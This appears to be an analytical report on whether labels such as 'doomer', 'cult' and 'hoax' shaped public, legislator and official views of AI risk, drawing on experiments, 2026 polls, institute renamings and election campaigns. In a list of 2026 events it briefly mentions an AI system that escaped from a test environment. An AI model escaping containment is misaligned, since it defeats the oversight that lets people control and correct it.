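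Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, came closer to linking particular coverage to later opinion. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and used software to score each sentence mentioning ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults repeatedly, asking how many days a week they read each outlet. For each person and outlet, they multiplied the days of reading by the number of ChatGPT articles in the four weeks before the survey and by the articles' average tone, then added up each person's results across outlets. For example, if someone reads a newspaper five days a week and it ran 20 articles with an average tone of −0.1, that newspaper adds 5 × 20 × −0.1, or −10, to the person's score.

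News coverage seems to have made people aware of ChatGPT without changing what they thought of it. Among people who hadn't heard of ChatGPT at the previous survey, the predicted share who would learn of it was 54 percent for those with high exposure to the coverage and 45 percent for those with low exposure. The tone of the coverage had no significant effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. Exposure to more opinionated coverage also had no measurable effect on how much they expected it to change society, with an estimate of about zero and a margin of error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations.

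The study measured exposure crudely, so its evidence against an effect is weaker than it looks. Two people who read the same newspaper equally often got the same score, even if one read every article about ChatGPT and the other read none. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller. The study also concerned a product that many people could try for themselves, and trying it is a better guide than a newspaper's tone. People can't judge the risk of human extinction from similar experience, so they may depend more on the news to judge AI risk.

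A similar study of labels would need several improvements:

- Human readers would have to record who used each label and about whom, and check how often they agreed.
- Participants would need to share records of the articles they opened, since few people remember which stories they saw.
- Surveys before and after would have to measure trust, policy support and willingness to act as well as belief.
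- The outlets would need to change their language at different times, because a national event that sends every newspaper to the same story makes their effects hard to separate.

The study would also need many readers. If someone reads two articles about AI risk a month and one in twenty uses "doomer", they will see the word about once every ten months. Headline experiments would be more practical, and some news websites already show random visitors different headlines to learn which attract more clicks. An outlet could vary only whether a headline refers to "AI doomers" or "AI safety researchers", record who opens the article, and invite everyone who saw either headline to take a short survey. The clicks would show whether the label keeps people from reading the warning.

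## Legislators, officials and experts

Labels may work differently on the legislators, officials, experts and journalists whose views affect policy directly. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, the column changed the views of policy professionals only about half as much as those of people recruited online, perhaps because the professionals already knew the arguments. Labels might affect their beliefs less for the same reason. But a senator who backs a bill or a professor who signs an open letter does so by name and in front of colleagues, so being associated with a labelled group could harm them more than it would an anonymous survey respondent.

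### An experiment on state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators and invite them to a webinar. Each legislator got one of six emails at random. The emails either told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank, and each kind had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

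The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with emails that only described the think tank. These are relative increases, so if 5 percent of legislators had responded to the plain email (a hypothetical figure), expert information would have raised that to 6.4 percent and stories to 6.7 percent. Confirming a difference as small as 0.3 percentage points would take more than 100,000 legislators per group. The result therefore doesn't show that stories work better than expert information, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that the two work about equally well.

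Legislators also engaged equally with the ethical and economic versions, whichever party they belonged to. This is useful evidence about frames, but the experiment didn't test derogatory labels, since none of the emails attacked their senders. Legislators can also engage with an email without agreeing with it. One might open an email about an "AI doomsday cult" out of curiosity and then be less willing to meet anyone from the group.

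Researchers could easily adapt the design by changing the description of the sender. Brennen (2025) reports in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience of substance use, so details about the messenger can matter. A think tank with effective altruist donors could truthfully mention them in a random half of its emails. This would measure how the association affects engagement, but not how the label "cult" does, since no think tank would call itself a cult.

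### Cues and mistaken impressions

Legislators rely on one another as well as on outside groups. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments in a state legislature to show that staff briefings and cues from colleagues affect the positions legislators take. A party leader who calls a bill's supporters "doomers" might therefore reduce votes for it, though the leader's opposition to the bill could have the same effect without the insult.

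A label could also mislead legislators about what the public thinks. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion and therefore misperceive it. Legislators who keep hearing that a small cult is behind the warnings could assume that few of their constituents are worried, even though polls show that many are. They might then oppose safety measures without changing their own minds about the risk. Researchers could test for this by asking legislators to guess their constituents' survey answers, but the experiments on labels have not done so.

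Derogatory labels used in national debates can probably reach state legislators. *Bottom Up?*, which analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators respond to national debates while staying engaged with local concerns. The public can also influence officials. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared the timing of public and official messages and found that public discussion of AI tends to precede federal policymakers' attention to it. The same method could show whether "doomer" spreads from the public to officials or the other way around, but timing alone wouldn't show that the word changed anyone's position.

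### What officials thought in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The surveys are now useful mainly as a baseline from before national politicians began to attack "doomers".

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
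| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

ChatGPT came out between the surveys and is the most likely reason for the change, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. The gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. If the attacks on doomers have since divided officials, a new survey with the same questions should find a wider gap. That alone wouldn't show that the labels were the cause, because other events since 2023 could also have widened it.

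Fifty-two percent of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and only 30 percent felt adequately informed, so they may not know enough about AI to resist the effect of a label. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects but differed over policy. A label that made AI seem to be a Democratic cause might therefore reduce Republican officials' support for regulation more than one that lowered their belief in the risk.

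State legislators in both parties also favored caution about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked to choose between two views, 73 percent said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy enough to address, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. But only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and with so few people in each party, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 16 points. The question also covered social and ethical risks, a category much broader than extinction.

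The survey asked legislators whom they thought they should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but members of both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. Being seen as an academic therefore helps someone who warns about AI, and labels like "doomer" or "cult" could remove that advantage by making a professor seem like an activist. This is only a plausible guess, because the survey didn't ask what legislators thought of people who warn about AI risk.

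Two Colorado bills fit the idea that academic support helps AI legislation win votes. In 2021, no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, which won more Republican votes. But the bills differed in many other ways. The first regulated insurers and centred on racial discrimination, while the second dealt with police and schools.

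Jacobson and colleagues also describe a dispute in Idaho over software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters of regulation first argued that the software might be racially biased, which one opponent dismissed as "a theoretical potential problem". The supporters then argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. Calling the danger speculative may have helped weaken the law, but opponents also argued that the existing bail system was worse, and the requirement would have been hard to apply.

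### Why institutes dropped "safety"

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The order of events in the United States suggests that ridicule of "safety" followed the change in policy rather than causing it.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, about five months before the American institute was renamed. When the name changed, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations". The new name reflected a position the administration had already taken. But critics had been mocking doomers since 2023 and may have helped persuade Trump's advisers before the election. To show that, researchers would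 need evidence that particular advisers had changed their minds.

Later events suggest that the change of name didn't settle much. Less than a year afterward, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a threat to national security. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the renamed institute. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, treats this as a humiliating reversal. Officials could reply that they had always cared about security and had objected only to rules they considered excessive. In either case, years of talk about doomers didn't prevent them from reviewing models once they had a concrete reason to worry. The security vocabulary may have made this easier, because officials could test for dangerous capabilities without adopting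 a word they had mocked.

The defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, did roughly the reverse by keeping an old phrase and changing its meaning. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" with immediate effect and said that the days of "equitable AI" were over. As with "hype" in the newspapers, counting uses of the phrase would miss the change. Comparing what the British institute tested before and after February 2025 would also be more informative than comparing its names.

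### The defence department and effective altruism

The defence department's attacks on effective altruism began with a contract dispute. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) puts the deal's value at roughly $200 million and reports that Michael, an under secretary, and other officials insisted that Anthropic's models be available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a post reproduced in a forum thread titled *Department of War*. He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

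The department had a practical reason to punish Anthropic, whatever the company's executives believed. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but that neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The dispute also wasn't mainly about extinction. The best test of the label's effect would be how the department treated a company that had no such ties and refused the same terms. If it treated that company equally harshly, the label probably made little difference. OpenAI isn't a suitable comparison because it made a deal with the department.

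By September, officials were using the label in a wider argument about regulation. An account linked to the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", then wrote that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The administration already opposed a slowdown, which it said would help China, so here too the policy seems to have come before the label. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it leads to legislation. That is a plausible account of what officials intended, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

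Some of this effort was aimed at officials. International Business Times' *Trump Allies Are Targeting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Over AI 'Doomerism'* (2026) reports that a memo on Amodei's perceived links to effective altruism was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), published the same day, describes a campaign to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". If every reader of the memo already opposed regulation, it may only have given them talking points, but it could have led any undecided readers to think that supporting Anthropic's proposals would look disloyal. Records showing that officials withdrew support after reading it would be the clearest evidence so far that a label changed policy.

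### Testimony about reputation

Some effective altruists say that their movement's image reduces its support among the people they most want to reach. They describe friends at leading universities who are wary of AI safety, and technically gifted people who avoid research on it. But they also partly blame their own side for philosophizing without enough technical knowledge, which could put off engineers even if they had never heard the movement called a cult.

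This testimony deserves some weight because insiders know about refusals that no survey records. It is also selective. People rarely give their full reasons for declining an invitation, and someone who finds the arguments weak may say "it sounds like a cult" because it is quicker than explaining why. Insiders may also find it easier to blame a label than to believe that good researchers considered their case and rejected it.

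Experts use the label "cult" against one another. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quotes Timnit Gebru's description of effective altruists as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics" while criticizing both Anthropic and the Pentagon. An insult from a respected colleague could matter more to a young researcher than one from a politician, because colleagues decide who gets jobs and grants. However, the movement's reputation may not be so bad. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch effective altruism, points out in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that most people familiar with its ideas support them, as Rethink Priorities' survey also found. But those people aren't necessarily legislators or senior scientists, and the legislators and senior scientists among them may be unusually hostile.

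Public signatures are better evidence than general impressions, but they are hard to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies suspected Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI among conservatives, of being a front for wealthy donors because effective altruists had a role in its origins. Yet more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The association clearly didn't deter everyone, but nobody knows how many people refused to sign, or how many of them would have signed the same letter from a group with no links to effective altruists.

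Humans First could help to answer this by recording whom it invites and how they reply. A stronger test would be to send the same letter to two random groups of officials and tell only one group about the sponsor's links to effective altruism. If fewer people in that group signed, but private support for the proposal was equal in both, the insiders' account would be right.

Small effects are hard to detect among officials because there are so few of them. If 2 percent of state legislators would normally sign and the association reduced this to 1.5 percent, detecting the drop would take about 10,800 legislators in each group, more than there are in the country. Researchers could get more from a smaller sample by showing each participant several proposals and randomly varying the sponsor of each. They could also include congressional staff and AI researchers.

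## The labels in American politics in 2026

In September 2026, the argument over whether to take AI risk seriously reached most Americans within about a week. Pollsters asked many questions over the following days, and some of the answers are evidence about whether the labels worked. But this was an uncontrolled test, since Americans heard the word "hoax" along with a lot of alarming news about AI.

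### From Coxon's warning to Trump's softer line

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published his warning on 8 September. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Landymore notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A Republican who followed the news that week heard a warning from Musk, whom many Republicans admire, and a dismissal from the president.

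Trump's tone later softened more than his policy did. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government still opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

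Public opinion may have influenced the president here, rather than the other way round. By early October, 67 percent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Disapproval that high gives a politician a good reason to stop calling the danger a hoax, whether or not the word had affected anyone's beliefs.

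### The autumn polls

Five polls from these weeks matter most. Public First, a London firm, interviewed people online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of likely voters from 15 and 16 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University released its poll on 30 September. On 8 October, Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

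| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Interviews 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Politico | Same | Same | Whether to pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| *Trump and AI* | Interviews 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
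| *Trump and AI* | Same | Same | "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy?" | 19% approve, 52% disapprove, 29% not sure |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
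| Quinnipiac University | Same | Same | Whether to require independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | Same | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Adults | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC | Same | Same | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |

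These percentages don't show a trend because the questions are too different. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone could reasonably tell Quinnipiac University that she is very concerned and tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate. She would also say no if a pollster asked whether extinction was likely. Jain asked roughly that question between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 percent of registered voters called extinction likely. The difference between 27 percent in June and 63 percent in September therefore doesn't mean that fear more than doubled over the summer.

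News coverage also rewords poll results. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that 63 percent saw "a real possibility" of AI destroying humanity. That phrase combines three answers, the most common of which was "moderate". Only 17 percent chose the strongest answer, while 22 percent said there was very little risk or none.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development when the alternative was to carry on. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Many people who pick "pause" from two options would probably pick "slow down" if they could. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

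Even the results of the two questions about Trump's performance are closer than they look. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved. In the likely-voter poll, only 52 percent did, but 29 percent were unsure, and 73 percent of those who gave an opinion disapproved.

Quinnipiac University's September poll repeated one earlier question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Fifty-three percent thought it would and 34 percent thought the reverse, little changed from March. Quinnipiac had already reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. So September's warnings and insults don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI much. Their views on extinction could still have changed, since the question didn't cover it.

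Like the earlier polls, these show that the labels had not discredited AI risk with the public, but they do not show whether concern would have been higher without the labels. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings.

### Whether "hoax" moved Trump's voters

Any large effect of the word "hoax" should have appeared among people who trust the president. The likely-voter poll, which began the day after Trump's posts, shows little deference to him on AI. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. When asked about their own priorities, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation, close to the Democrats' 80 and 10 percent.

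Republicans were also unsure what the president wanted. Forty-two percent thought Trump gave most priority to innovation, and 28 percent thought he gave it to safety. At least 15 percent of Republicans must have put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first. Many Republicans may not have learned the president's position by 16 September, in which case they couldn't have followed it. "Safety" is also a broad word, and a voter who chooses it could still agree with Trump that extinction is a fantasy.

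Politico's poll offers a better test, because interviewing began the day before Trump's posts and ended the day after. Someone with the original responses could compare Trump voters interviewed on 13 September with those interviewed on 15 September. Political scientists often use accidents of timing like this one. But if the interviews were spread evenly and a third of the respondents had voted for Trump, there would be only about 230 of his voters per day, and the margin of error on the difference between the two days would be about 9 points. People who answer an online survey promptly may also differ from those who answer on the last day. The comparison could reveal a collapse in concern among Trump's supporters, but it would miss an effect of a few points, which is what the experiments on labels suggest.

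A collapse in concern among Trump voters seems unlikely, because 60 percent of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity across the three days of polling. Harris voters and Trump voters were equally likely to call it "almost certain".

### How large the partisan gap is

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the clearest sign of division. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 percent to 44 percent.

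Trump's "hoax" posts almost certainly didn't cause this. YouGov had published the comparison by 15 September, the day after the posts, so the interviews were probably over before he posted. If any labels were responsible, they were older ones, such as "Doomer Industrial Complex", which David Sacks used as an attack in November 2025.

The partisan gap varied widely across other questions from 2026. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that Republicans, Democrats and independents were about equally likely to consider AI at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a very large partisan gap in late September.

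| Date in 2026 | Question | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February–1 March (YouGov) | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| July (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Published by 15 September (YouGov) | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
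| 13–15 September (The Express Tribune) | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 13–15 September (The Express Tribune) | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 15–16 September (*Trump and AI*) | Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September (YouGov) | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The 10-point gap on the risk of destruction and the 24-point gap a few days later come from different questions, so they don't show that "hoax" split the country. Some rows also compare parties while others compare ideologies, and liberals tend to differ more from conservatives than Democrats do from Republicans.

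The table suggests that the partisan gap depends on what people take the question to be about. Most people in both parties agree that AI carries risks. Republicans and Democrats differ more when asked how strongly they feel about the danger or whether to stop development. According to Goddard, Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping ahead of China, and Politico's respondents as a whole were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. A conservative may oppose a pause because the US could fall behind China, without thinking that anyone who wants one belongs to a cult.

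YouGov's main question asks how concerned people are about a possibility, so the answers reflect both belief and feeling. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance might be very concerned, while a fatalist who expects it might not be concerned at all. In a forum discussion titled *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, one commenter thought the wording probably biased the results, though he considered YouGov a reputable pollster. A biased question can still show a trend if its wording stays the same and the word "concerned" hasn't taken on a more partisan meaning. By 2026, a liberal might have said "very concerned" partly to express a low opinion of Trump and the technology executives around him.

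### Why liberals changed and conservatives didn't

Some of the movement in YouGov's figures could be noise. If about 300 conservatives answered each survey, the margin of error on the change among them is about 8 points, so their concern could have fallen by as much as 9 points or risen by as much as 7. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to dismiss as noise, and so is the 20-point difference between the two changes, which would have a margin of about 11 points.

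Some people may also have changed groups. A worried conservative who now calls himself a moderate no longer counts in the conservative figure, but this probably explains little. If a tenth of the conservatives of 2023 had left the group, and three-quarters of those who left were worried about AI, concern among those who stayed would have been about 42 percent instead of 45. Many more would have had to leave to hide a rise like the one among liberals.

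Labels could have kept conservatives from becoming more worried about AI. On this account, three years of rapid progress would have worried them about as much as it worried liberals if people they trusted hadn't dismissed the warnings. Coppock's experiments give this some support, since they suggest that the same news should move both groups in the same direction. The timing fits less well, because hardly any Americans knew what effective altruism was in early 2025, and the administration's loudest attacks on doomers came later that year. That left perhaps a year for the labels to affect ordinary conservatives' views. If the labels had an effect, yearly answers to YouGov's question should show conservative concern rising until 2025 and then falling back. If concern stayed flat throughout, something other than the labels must have kept it flat from the start.

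The size of this difference is also a problem, because Wood measured a far smaller one for "conspiracy theory". Hearing a label for a year could have a larger effect than reading it once, but nobody has shown that repetition can increase an effect from a few points to twenty.

Party cues could explain the same figures by moving liberals. Trump returned to office in January 2025, opposed a slowdown and often appeared with the heads of technology companies. In the likely-voter poll, 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy and 4 percent approved. Liberals who see AI as Trump's project have a new reason to fear it, whether or not anyone says "doomer". If this explanation is right, liberal concern should have risen mostly after January 2025, and liberals should have become more negative about AI in general, including on matters unrelated to extinction.

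The YouGov survey from February and March 2026 complicates this a little. Only 46 percent of Democrats were concerned that any technology would end the human race, and that should include everyone who feared AI would do so. Liberals may already have been much more worried than other Democrats, or naming AI may bring a particular danger to mind. But a good part of the rise may also have come in the spring and summer of 2026, more than a year after Trump took office. In that case, news about AI would explain it better than the change of president.

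AI systems improved quickly, one escaped from a test environment, more researchers spoke publicly about extinction, and distrust of AI companies grew. These events alone should have raised concern among conservatives as well. Gallup found that Republicans had also lost trust in how businesses use AI, yet conservatives were no more worried about the end of humanity in 2026 than in 2023.

Experience with AI products may also have contributed. In an earlier survey, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. If liberals took up AI faster than conservatives, their concern could have grown faster without any influence from politicians. However, frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so using AI tools may not be what worried them.

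The most plausible explanation combines several of these. Events probably made everyone more concerned, dislike of Trump and the companies added to that concern among liberals, and something offset it among conservatives. The offset could come from a label, but it could equally come from loyalty to a president who favours fast development or from the argument about China. YouGov's figures don't show which. Asking the same people the same question again after Trump's softer remarks in November would help, because the effect of a cue from Trump should weaken when he changes his tone, while a belief that doomers are cranks might last.

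### The attacks on Alex Bores

In 2026, Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He had sponsored a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He became the first target of Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state rules on AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it began with commitments of more than $100 million for races across the country. Groups that favour AI regulation, including one that Anthropic helped to fund, spent money to support Bores. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

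His defeat is little evidence of the effect of the word "doomer", since much of the advertising against him attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the federal immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI risk. That charge could hurt any candidate in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for those authorities. The choice of attack is also weak evidence about labels. Professional campaigners had a strong reason to choose the attack that would lose Bores the most votes, and they seem to have preferred immigration to mockery of his views on AI. They may have expected voters who already distrusted AI companies to find the mockery unconvincing.

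Bores's supporters argued that the attacks backfired, because they brought him publicity and donations and let him present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. His loss doesn't disprove this, since he might have lost by more without the attacks. But a rise in his support after the advertisements began wouldn't prove it either. Voters learn more about every candidate as a primary approaches, and in a crowded field, a rival's mistake or an endorsement could easily move the polls as much.

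Leading the Future presumably chose to attack Bores because he was prominent and had a real chance of winning. Comparing him with candidates it ignored would therefore mix the effect of the attacks with the effects of those qualities. Both sides also spent money, so his result reflects both the attacks and the replies.

### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties talked about AI, but mostly about job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A voter can care about these issues without having an opinion about extinction or the people who predict it. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot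 measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour safety measures did well.

That record does not prove that calling opponents doomers loses elections, because it has simpler explanations. Only 37 percent of likely voters approved of Trump's performance in mid-September, so Republicans were heading for losses whatever anyone said about AI. Campaign groups also choose which candidates to support, and a group that backs likely winners will look influential even if its money does not change any results.

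AI may not have been a weakness for Republicans. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on 15 September, the day after the "hoax" posts, that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. It was the party's only good result in that poll. By October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, Ortutay and Sanders reported. If AI had mattered much to most voters, the Republicans' September lead on it should have helped them do better in November.

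Concern about a catastrophe often has little effect on how people vote. Another commenter in the discussion of YouGov's question pointed to a survey in which more than half of young people said climate change had doomed humanity, although support for Europe's green parties had not surged. Jain's poll suggests that the same is true of AI. A label could therefore change how people think about AI risk without visibly affecting election results.

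A campaign could find out more by mailing one of two leaflets to randomly chosen precincts, one calling an opponent an "AI doomer" and the other criticizing the same opponent's AI policy without the word, and then comparing the vote counts. It would have to compare precincts rather than individual voters because ballots are secret. Measuring beliefs as well as votes would also require surveying residents afterwards, since a leaflet might lose a candidate votes by making her sound strange, without making anyone less afraid of AI.
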